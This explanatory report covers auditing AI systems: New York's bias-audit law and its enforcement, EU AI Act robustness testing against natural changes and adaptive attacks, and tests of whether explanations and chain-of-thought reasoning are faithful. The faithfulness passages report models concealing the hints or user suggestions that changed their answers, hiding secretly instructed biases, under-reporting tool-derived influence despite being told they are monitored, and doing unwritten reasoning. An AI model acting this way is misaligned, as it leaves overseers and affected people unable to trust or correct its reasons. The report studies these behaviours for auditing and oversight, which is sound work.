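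Employers and software companies have nevertheless drawn broad conclusions from the audits. One software company wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

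Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which auditors said they had difficulty getting the data they needed and worried that loose rules would let less scrupulous people choose favourable data. The worry is reasonable because the department lets an employer restrict its data to a particular region or period, as long as the audit explains the restriction.

### How much could missing data hide?

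Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and in several audits they far outnumbered those who did. The city forbids auditors from guessing, for example by inferring race from a name. This rule prevents misclassification, but it means the ratios are calculated only from applicants who chose to answer.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing answers could move a ratio. Let *applied* and *selected* be the known numbers for a group, and let *x* be the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The group's rate is lowest if all *x* belong to it and the tool rejected every one of them, and highest if all *x* belong to it and the tool selected every one:

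lowest rate = selected / (applied + x)

highest rate = (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Dividing a group's lowest and highest possible selection rates by the rate of the most selected group gives the bounds on its impact ratio. Suppose the tool selected 40 of 100 women, 20 other applicants did not state their sex, and the most selected group's rate is 0.5. If all 20 were women and none were selected, the rate for women is 40/120 = 0.33 and the ratio is 0.67. If all 20 were women and all were selected, the rate is 60/120 = 0.5 and the ratio is 1. The published ratio of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 is compatible with both a clear breach of the four-fifths rule and equal selection rates.

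Missing data can make the ratio much more uncertain for a small group than for a large one. In the city's sample audit of a CV-screening tool, 250 people have an unknown sex or race. If all 250 had left out both, the ratio could lie anywhere from 0.81 to 1.17 for women, of whom 1,181 applied, and from 0.05 to 1.84 for Native American women, of whom 17 applied.

In the published audits that gave the necessary numbers, 70 per cent of the lower bounds fell below 0.8. The actual ratios may be higher, because the calculation puts every unknown applicant into one group and leaves the comparison rate unchanged. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that unknown applicants were distributed among the groups in the same proportions as known ones, the share of lower bounds below 0.8 fell to 28 per cent. Under this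 assumption, in the example with equal numbers of men and women, 10 of the 20 unknown applicants would be women, and the ratio would lie between 0.73 and 0.91.

The milder assumption may also be wrong, because people who expect discrimination could be more reluctant to state their race. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools discriminate, but together they show that many reassuring ratios depend on people the audit has no information about.

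An auditor could narrow the range with data the employer already has. The employer knows whether the tool selected each of the 20 people, though not their sex. If the tool selected 9 of them and rejected 11, the lowest possible selection rate for women is 40/111 and the highest is 49/109. With the same comparison rate, the ratio lies between 0.72 and 0.90 instead of between 0.67 and 1. Local Law 144 requires only a count of applicants whose group is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to publish both the selection rate for those applicants and the resulting bounds.

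### Employers who published nothing

The published audits may also be an unrepresentative sample. About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and the required notices to applicants from 13 (3 per cent).

The 95 per cent of employers for which the students found no audit may not all have been breaking the law. Some used no such tool, and some may have posted an audit where the students did not find it. Others may have decided that their tool fell outside the law, a decision that nobody outside the company can easily challenge. Two employers could use the same software but have different legal duties because they give it different weight in their decisions. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation,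 in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer should have published one.

This discretion probably makes the published ratios look better than the full set would. An employer that dislikes its audit result has a reason to keep it private or to give the tool less formal weight in its decisions. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues calculate that a continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit might help someone bring one. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain why nearly all the ratios they saw were above 0.8.

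Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to avoid AI hiring tools even though the city was not enforcing it. This could mean a return to human screening that nobody audits, though a supporter of the law might equally count it as a success. Employers with staff in several places also object to having to follow a growing number of different rules. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) discusses Local Law 144 alongside an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that requires notice when employers use AI and prohibits its discriminatory use in employment decisions. The Illinois law adds to employers' paperwork, but unlike New York's audit requirement, it also addresses the outcome of using AI.

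### What state auditors found in the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed audits from 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

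Those 17 possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Nobody has fully investigated them, and one company could account for several. The 32 companies the city checked came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell University and the ACLU, so the sample left out any company that used a tool but published nothing.

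The city relied mainly on complaints to find such companies, but 75 per cent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department had a formal workbook for investigations and access to the city's technology office, but had made little use of either. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller's office concluded that it did have this power and rarely used it.

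In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head at the time had already told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had seen few complaints. She described its approach as "education-first". These are fair points about a law that gave a technical job to a consumer protection agency. But the low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance if most callers can't get through and applicants seldom know that a tool has assessed them.

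In its reply to the Comptroller, the department denied that there was evidence of widespread non-compliance and again cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints, more technical advice and closer checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations without them, or investigate all of the possible violations. Timko and Schmidt, who report this reply, work for DCI, the firm behind most of the ratios above 1. DCI sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, though it could also face closer scrutiny of its own work.

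The department has since gained new leadership and more resources. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division under Commissioner Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It names algorithmic decisions as an area of scrutiny and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine had given a speech on the city's strategy for regulating AI, with an emphasis on enforcing existing laws.

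Local Law 144's requirements appear largely unchanged. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research on how such tools affect the city's own employees, but does not amend Local Law 144. More investigators could find employers that skip the yearly audit and challenge auditors who use the wrong comparison group, but they could not penalise an employer under the law for an impact ratio of 0.5. The department refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

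## What would show that a system is robust?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. New York's law gives auditors a formula but no pass mark, and the Act provides neither for robustness. As with accuracy, the provider has to decide what level is appropriate.

### What Article 15 covers

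Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compared the article's wording with machine learning research. Researchers often use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, but the Act separates the two. Nolte and colleagues interpret robustness in the Act as concerning unintentional causes, such as errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and cybersecurity as concerning deliberate ones. A badly typed message that confuses the benefits chatbot is therefore a robustness problem, while a message designed to trick it is a cybersecurity problem.

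In discussing misuse, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) instead uses "robustness" under the same article to mean a system's ability to keep working as intended when people deliberately try to get round its safeguards. The label can matter legally because, under the AI Act's *Recital 77*, a digital product that meets the EU's general cybersecurity rules may also count as meeting the Act's cybersecurity requirement, but the robustness and accuracy requirements still apply. A provider might therefore be able to cover attacks with evidence it prepared for the cybersecurity rules, but still have to show how its chatbot copes with typing errors.

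Nolte and colleagues found that the Act leaves several other things open. One paragraph of Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while another requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". If a second copy of the benefit rules, on a separate server, would prevent two short failures a year, "as resilient as possible" suggests that the provider should pay for it. Under "appropriate", the provider could argue that the failures are acceptable. "Consistently" is also unclear, since it could mean that accuracy stays the same from month to month or that the same question always gets the same answer. The Act does not define "lifecycle" or settle how accuracy relates to robustness. The requirements also apply to whole systems, whereas many technical methods test only a model.

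Practical guidance has not yet filled these gaps. A compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (November 2026) leaves the provider to state what numerical threshold counts as an appropriate level of robustness.

### Robust to what?

A system can only be robust to particular changes. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that must keep a stated minimum accuracy when the test images contain random noise of a stated severity. Passing this test would not show that the classifier stays accurate when images contain blur or fog.

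The company needs separate claims about how the benefits chatbot handles natural changes, deliberate attacks and failures of connected components. The claims in this table are invented, and all concern version 2.3.

| Change | Conditions | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Natural change | Testers describe the circumstances of 500 past applicants in four ways: in full sentences, in short phone messages with typing errors, with the facts in a different order, and in a learner's English | The chatbot gives the right verdict all four times for at least 90% of applicants |
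| Deliberate attack | Five security specialists spend 40 hours each trying to obtain another resident's details through the public website. They know how the filter works and can change their approach after each failure | No specialist succeeds |
| Component failure | On a copy of the live system, engineers disconnect the store of benefit rules, slow it down or replace it with last year's version during 300 conversations | The chatbot never gives a verdict on eligibility, and gives the office's phone number in at least 98% of conversations |

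The claim about natural change depends on the four descriptions containing the same facts. If a tester shortens a message and leaves out the mention of a child, the right verdict may change, so a caseworker should check the descriptions first. Reworded old cases also can't represent a new population, so if the city opens the benefit to students, the company will need cases from students.

The table's claim about attacks depends on a threat model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. A single successful attack under those assumptions would refute the claim. A broader promise, such as "Nobody can obtain another resident's details", would be better, but no test could confirm it.

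In their map of the AI Act, Buscemi and colleagues list three checks relevant to component failures: whether engineers have deliberately caused faults in realistic conditions, whether backup components exist, and whether the system can hand control to a person. Only the first is a test. The others are controls, which a company could satisfy with a backup that contains last year's rules and a handover to a phone that nobody answers. The claim in the table therefore concerns what the resident sees when a component fails.

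### Four measures of the same chatbot

The choice of measure can also change which system looks best. Let pᵢ be the chance that the chatbot gives the right verdict on case i in a single try. Four common measures are:

- Average accuracy: the mean of pᵢ over all cases.
- Worst-group accuracy: the mean of pᵢ in whichever group has the lowest mean.
- Consistency over k tries: the mean of pᵢᵏ, which is the chance of getting a case right every time if the tries are independent.
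- Worst case under attack: the share of cases in which the verdict stays right under every attack the testers try.

Suppose the company has four candidate versions of the chatbot and measures each one's consistency over five tries. In these invented figures, every version performs worst for second-language applicants.

| Version | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Right on all five tries | Right under every attack tried |
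|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **96%** | 78% | 84% | 41% |
| B | 94% | **91%** | 82% | 48% |
| C | 93% | 85% | **90%** | 37% |
| D | 91% | 83% | 80% | **72%** |

Each version comes first on one measure. Version A has the best average, but it is last for second-language applicants, second for consistency and third under attack.

Version A's weakness with second-language applicants lowers its average only slightly because the group is small. If 100 of 1,000 cases come from these applicants, the chatbot can get 78 of those and 882 of the other 900 right, for a total of 960. Version C is less accurate than Version A on a single try but more consistent, because it mostly gets the same cases wrong each time. Version A's errors are spread over more cases, so more residents could get a different verdict by asking again.

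The benefits office should probably give most weight to worst-group accuracy, since many residents will ask only once. Consistency matters more for a system that repeats a task thousands of times without supervision. The result under attack could be decisive if a successful attack would expose personal data.

### How consistent are current models?

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google measured consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 families of four prompts. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that require the same skill but change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. They gave each prompt six times to each of 18 models.

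The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a correct answer on four tries at each of the four prompts in a family, the same models averaged 86 per cent.

The stricter score comes from the six tries. If a model gets a prompt right c times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

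where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. The family's score is the product of the four results. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on three of the prompts and one mistake on the fourth. Its accuracy on a single try is 23/24, or 96 per cent, but its family score is 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33 per cent.

A fall was therefore inevitable, and it could have been much larger. If a model had an independent 97 per cent chance of being right on each try, it would get all 16 right only 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models did better than this because their errors were concentrated on particular prompts. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from prompts a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from prompts it sometimes got right.

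An auditor can find erratic answers by repeating a question, but needs new wordings or images to find a variant that the system always gets wrong. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models answered that variant wrongly in 78 of 108 tries, but the other three prompts in only 11 of 324. An auditor who used only those three would have thought the models quite reliable.

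The stricter measure also widened the differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try but by 29.4 points on the family score. Some models changed places. GPT-6.1 Sol was slightly ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on a single try and slightly behind on the family score, but both gaps were well within the margin of error.

Scores also depended on settings and the type of input. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its accuracy on a single try fell from 95.6 to 90.9 per cent, and its family score from 80.5 to 63.1. A provider that reduces reasoning to save money after an audit can't rely on the old result. The top nine models had family scores of 83 to 97 per cent on text alone and 64 to 89 per cent on prompts with images. If the benefits chatbot accepts photographs of payslips, the company should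 test those separately.

The 86 per cent figure does not estimate how reliable these models are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in a development panel had failed. However, 16 of the 18 models they evaluated came out after they had finished collecting prompts. They tested the models without tools or added instructions, so the results do not describe deployed systems. They did not ask people to answer the same questions repeatedly, but individuals got 91 per cent of the original prompts right on one attempt, so people would probably fall well short of 100 per cent on the stricter measure too.

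Fair variants are also difficult to write. Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of the 251 families that people had found easy enough, because of problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. An auditor who doesn't check for such problems may blame the system for faults in the test.

Inconsistency can also be a problem in deployed systems. In one of Paul and Nandy's case studies, a company ran its advisory chatbot with a setting that adds randomness to the choice of words, and did not record the setting for each request. Two customers could ask the same question and get contradictory advice, and the company could not use its records to find out why.

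### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

The result under attack depends on which attacks the testers try. Adding an attack to the set can lower the share of cases that survive every attack, or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. Therefore

share that survives all possible attacks ≤ share that survives the attacks tried

Version D's 72 per cent means that attackers can cause a wrong verdict in at least 28 per cent of cases. Attacks outside the test might succeed in some of the other cases too. The company would like a lower limit on the chatbot's robustness, but a fixed set of attacks gives only an upper limit.

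An adaptive attacker changes approach after each failure and may need to succeed only once. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Real attackers may do better, because they can learn from their failures and from each other. A developer that knows the test set can block those particular attacks without fixing the underlying weakness, and the test score would then overstate the system's robustness.

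Results can vary a lot between attack sets even when nobody adapts. Paul and Nandy's other case study tested a system that writes marketing copy. Its safety filter blocked 99.2 per cent of overtly harmful outputs, but let through 34 per cent of subtly misleading claims in a set of 150 probes. A company that ran only the first test could have honestly reported that its filter was almost perfect. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their robustness checks depend on the quality of the attack set, and their rule for setting a pass mark can't correct for a weak set.

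Fixed sets are still useful, because running the same set after each update can show whether an old weakness has returned. But to test how well a system resists determined attackers, an auditor should also let skilled people adapt their methods, and should report the testers' goal, access, knowledge of the defences and hours spent. If five specialists fail after 200 hours in total, that is fairly good evidence that the attack is difficult for people like them, though a sixth might still succeed. As Nolte and colleagues point out, attackers adapt, so nobody can guarantee full protection. It would make little sense to read "appropriate" as requiring such a guarantee.

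Mathematical proof can sometimes provide the missing lower limit. Owotogbe and colleagues describe formal verification, which can establish whether a robustness condition holds for every input in a defined range. For an image classifier, the range could be every image that differs from the original by no more than a set amount per pixel. The proof covers attacks nobody has thought of, but only within that range, and it can require a lot of computing. A useful range is much harder to define for a chatbot, because two messages can share most of their words and mean opposite things.

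### Which requirements would change an auditor's work?

Owotogbe and colleagues set out to establish what any framework for robustness audits should require. They screened 2,890 records, retained 74 studies and derived 43 requirements. After surveying 128 practitioners, they refined the wording and added a 44th requirement.

Many of the 44 are general good practice, such as training staff and making reports readable. Others would change what an auditor tests or concludes. The right-hand column gives examples of how they apply to the benefits chatbot.

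| Requirement | What it would mean for the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|
| State the changes tested and justify any exclusions | The report discloses that nobody tested photographs of payslips |
| Compare robustness across relevant groups | The auditor finds the 78% behind version A's average |
| Investigate failures across the whole system | The auditor checks whether a wrong refusal came from the model or an outdated rule |
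| Identify outside suppliers and how limited access to them restricts the conclusion | The report explains that the auditor could not inspect the language model |
| Test whether a remedy works and what it costs | The auditor measures how many attacks a new filter stops and how many legitimate questions it blocks |
| Limit the conclusion to what the available resources allowed | An auditor with time for only 50 attacks does not describe the chatbot as secure |

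The requirement to investigate the whole system could keep a company from fixing the wrong thing. If the chatbot refuses people because its rules are out of date, retraining the model won't help. Owotogbe and colleagues want the auditor to reproduce the failure, check whether the evidence supports the suspected cause, and state which interactions between components remain untested. They also want a new assessment after important changes, since drift can make an old result misleading.

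The survey is weak evidence that the full list is right. Respondents agreed with the requirements in 81 per cent of ratings, and even the least popular requirement had 72 per cent support. But people easily agree with a sensible statement when somebody else will have to carry it out. Such uniform support also does little to help an auditor who has time for only ten of the 44 requirements choose among them. One respondent warned against "over-burdening low risk systems", a reasonable concern for small companies.

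The sample has limits too. Owotogbe and colleagues invited 1,720 people, mostly through the software site GitHub, and 8 per cent responded. About 40 per cent of the final sample had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. Nobody rated the requirement about outside suppliers, because the researchers added it after two respondents raised the issue. That requirement may still be one of the most useful, since many companies build products on language models they can't inspect.

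Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated how well the requirements work in real audits. A test could give two audit teams the same system with known weaknesses, have only one team use the requirements, and compare how many weaknesses each team finds and how long each takes.

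## What would show that an explanation is good enough?

A robustness test may reveal that the benefits chatbot sometimes gives the wrong verdict, but a resident who gets one also needs to know the reason for it. Explanation clauses are hard to test because they cover several duties towards different people. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the organisation using it instructions for interpreting the output and using it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output. Article 86 lets a person significantly harmed by a decision demand that the organisation that made it explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already give that right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, covers fully automated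 decisions.

| Duty | Who has to understand | Purpose | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Staff of the organisation using the system | Using it only for suitable cases | Staff read the instructions, then sort cases into suitable and unsuitable |
| Article 14 | The people overseeing it | Noticing and correcting wrong outputs | Overseers review cases that include known errors |
| Article 86 and the GDPR | The person affected | Deciding whether and how to challenge the decision | People read the explanation, then predict which changes would have reversed the decision |

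An explanation that suits one audience may be useless to another. A manual with error rates for each kind of loan would help a bank's risk team, but a refused applicant needs to know what to dispute. The Act doesn't specify how good any of these explanations must be. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that Article 14 doesn't set a threshold for "correctly interpret" or give a way to verify it. They think a provider could technically comply with images meant to highlight the parts of an input the model relied on, even if they were a poor guide to how the model worked.

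Courts have said more about explanations for the person affected. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a GDPR judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. The Austrian court handling the dispute saw clear signs that this information did not match the profiling behind the refusal.

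The judges held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, because people can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, a company that invokes trade secrets must show the protected information to a regulator or court instead of simply refusing, and the regulator or court decides how much the person may see.

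"Actually applied" means that a clear and polite explanation still fails if it is false. The suggestion about different data also lets auditors test the explanation by changing the data and running the system again.

### Testing the reasons for a refused loan

An explanation is faithful if the factors it names are the ones that drove the output. In a hypothetical case, a bank's lending assistant, built on a language model, refuses an applicant who earns €3,000 a month and repays €1,260 on existing debts. The refusal letter says the reason is that repayments take up 42 per cent of her income, and that the bank would have approved her at 35 per cent. An auditor copies the application, lowers the repayments to €1,050, which is 35 per cent, and changes nothing else. Because the assistant's answers can vary, the auditor runs each version 20 times. The assistant refuses the original every time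 and approves the copy 19 times, which supports the letter's claim. If it had approved the copy only 4 times, the applicant could have paid off a debt and reapplied, but she would probably have been refused again.

This test can't detect a reason that the letter leaves out. The applicant wrote in short, informal sentences, so the auditor rewrites her application in formal English and leaves the debts at 42 per cent. The assistant now approves it 13 times out of 20. The letter was right about the debts, but it left out the effect of her writing style. She could have changed her style much more easily than her debts, and knowing that it counted might have given her grounds for a complaint.

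To test whether style matters generally, the auditor makes a formal and an informal version of 400 applications and runs each version once. The decision is the same in 368 pairs. The assistant approves only the formal version in 26 pairs and only the informal version in 6. If style made no difference, changes in each direction would be about equally common, and a split this uneven would occur only about once in 2,000 tests. Formal writing raises the approval rate by (26 − 6)/400, or 5 percentage points. The assistant mentions style in its reasons in only 3 of the 32 pairs where the decision changed.

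Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran tests like this on seven models, covering hiring, university admissions and loan decisions, the last with 2,500 synthetic applications. They used a language model to suggest factors that might affect decisions and to write the paired versions. They reported a factor as a hidden influence if it had a statistically significant effect and the model cited it in its reasoning for no more than 30 per cent of the decisions that changed. A formal tone raised loan approvals by 3.3 percentage points for one of Google's Gemma 3 models and by 4.4 for a larger one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as belonging to a minority religion, and cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the decisions that changed.

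These effects are small, and most of the models date from 2025. The rewriting may also have changed more than the intended factor, although a quality check removed 42 per cent of the proposed factors. To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply certain biases, either secretly or openly. The method detected 85 per cent of the secret biases and never flagged an open one as secret. But it can only find factors that a person or a model thinks to test.

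A bank could avoid leaving anything out by listing every possible factor in every letter. An auditor therefore also has to count how often explanations include factors that made no difference to the decision.

An explanation method is stable if it gives similar reasons for similar cases. The auditor could add €5 to each applicant's income and count how often the main reason changes. Arcuschin and colleagues describe a pair of applications with the same ratio of debt to income. Claude Sonnet 4 treated that ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Stability is weak evidence, because a bank that gave debt as the reason in every letter would also be stable. However, an auditor can look for inconsistencies from the letters alone, without running the system.

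Reasons can also depend on the method that produces them. Before language models wrote their own explanations, researchers and companies often used feature-attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP, which score how much each input contributed to a prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) reported that popular methods often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction and that practitioners lacked a principled way to choose between them. A bank could therefore choose whichever method produced the reasons it was most comfortable giving.

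An explanation is useful if people who have it can predict or correct the system better than people who don't, and even a faithful and stable explanation may not meet that standard. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested prediction by looking for odd behaviour in language models and editing the prompts to find its cause. In one case, a Gemma model misstated the range of numbers a short piece of code could return. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 tries when the code called its inputs "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when it called them "a" and "b".

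Karvonen and colleagues then gave AI agents the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could use one of three tools that turn a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved the predictions for either model studied. The output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. One tool's output stated the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, but there researchers had trained the behaviour into the model, so that success may not carry over to ordinary use. Human overseers might do better or worse with these tools than the AI agents did.

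### Does a model's written reasoning reveal what drove its answer?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning looks like an explanation of the answer. Researchers usually test its faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

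In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young then used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Among hints that had influenced their answers, models acknowledged 79.4 per cent of those presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5 per cent of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

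These percentages also depend on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, nearly twice its earlier score, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion study, scored the same 10,276 responses in three ways and got overall rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent. A pass mark of 80 per cent would therefore mean little unless the auditor fixed the hints and the scoring rule first.

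Applicants and customers normally see only the final answer, which tends to reveal less than the reasoning. In a rough keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open models, acknowledged 93 per cent of hints in its reasoning and none in its answers.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested the final answers of eleven leading models, some of them recent, on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. The user tentatively suggested an answer to each question, and the model had to end its response with a line naming any information its answer depended on. The researchers also asked each question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave that answer at most once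 in the four repeats.

They scored the models on balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions named + share of other suggestions not named)

A model that always credited the user, or never did, would score 0.5.

| Model | Named the suggestion when it was influential | Named it when it was not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
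| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |

GPT-5 mini omitted the user's influence least often, but it credited the user almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference as when it had. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to disclose the influence in nine of every ten cases where a suggestion changed its answer, even though the instructions asked it to. These omissions affected fairly few answers, because it was influenced in only 126 cases, the fewest of the eleven models.

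Training can improve these statements. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on its own answers, correcting only the last line to match the results of the repeated runs. Its balanced accuracy on the same 1,708 questions rose from 0.53 to 0.79. When they instead trained the model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, the improvement did not carry over to the final answer.

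AI agents pose a further problem because they get much of their information from emails, files and searches. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models clues to a user's preferences, such as political views. When their answers followed the preference, all 15 models recorded that decision in their reasoning less often if the clue came from a tool than if it came from the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as an email chain, than when they read a summary. Telling models that their reasoning would be monitored did not reliably close the gap. An auditor should therefore test the lending assistant by planting factors in the bank statements it retrieves as well as in the application form.

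Some of a model's work may never appear in writing. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that adding meaningless filler text raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8 to 57 per cent on one task and from 71.8 to 81.8 per cent on another. The filler contained no reasoning, so the model must have used it to do work that it did not write down. Written reasoning can still suggest which factors an auditor should test, but it is poor evidence that no other factor mattered.

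### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Overseers need explanations mainly to notice when the system is wrong. Buscemi and colleagues list seven checks for human oversight, including whether an operator can take control at any time and whether logs record the system's actions. A loan officer who had a working override button but never disagreed with the assistant would pass both. To test whether its officers notice errors, the bank has to give them cases with known errors and count how many they catch.

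Suppose 40 loan officers each review 50 of the assistant's recommendations, including 5 that the bank has deliberately made wrong. Half of the officers also see the assistant's reasons. Before the test, the bank decides that officers must catch at least 80 per cent of the errors and overturn no more than 5 per cent of the correct recommendations. Without the second limit, an officer could pass by rejecting every recommendation. The results are again invented.

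| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | 62 of 100 | 51 of 100 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 27 of 900 | 18 of 900 |

Neither group passes. The officers who saw reasons agreed with the assistant more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the reasons seem to have made them trust it more without improving their judgment. If the bank had only asked officers whether they found the reasons helpful, it might have concluded that oversight was working well.

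An explanation can make people worse at catching a model's mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports several experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated property prices with help from a statistical model. The models all gave the same predictions, but they used either two or eight features of a property, and only some participants could see how the model weighed them. People who could see how the two-feature model worked were better at predicting its estimates. However, people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

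An explanation can therefore help people predict what a model will do but make it harder for them to correct its mistakes, and Article 14 is mostly about correction. These participants were not professionals reviewing a language model, so a bank would still need to test its own officers. The test should include errors with convincing but false reasons, since those are probably the hardest to catch. The errors should be mixed into ordinary work, because officers who know they are being tested will look more carefully than usual. The bank should also make sure that no planted refusal reaches a real applicant.

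### Simpler models, or a better right to appeal?

Some researchers would rather replace opaque models than explain them. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in a 2019 article that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can follow directly. Rudin reasoned that an explanation added to an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the model. Rudin also disputed that opaque models are generally more accurate on structured data such as loan records.

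This is a strong argument for the bank. If it used a short scorecard, with points for debts, income and missed payments, the calculation would be the reason for each refusal, and writing style would have no hidden effect. The argument is less helpful for the benefits chatbot, which has to understand residents' own descriptions of their lives.

A model that people can follow can still be a bad one. Amsterdam's Smart Check was built so that people could trace its predictions, but it still flagged groups unequally and did no better than caseworkers. The people affected would also need more than the scorecard, because the Court of Justice held that a complex formula alone is not an intelligible explanation.

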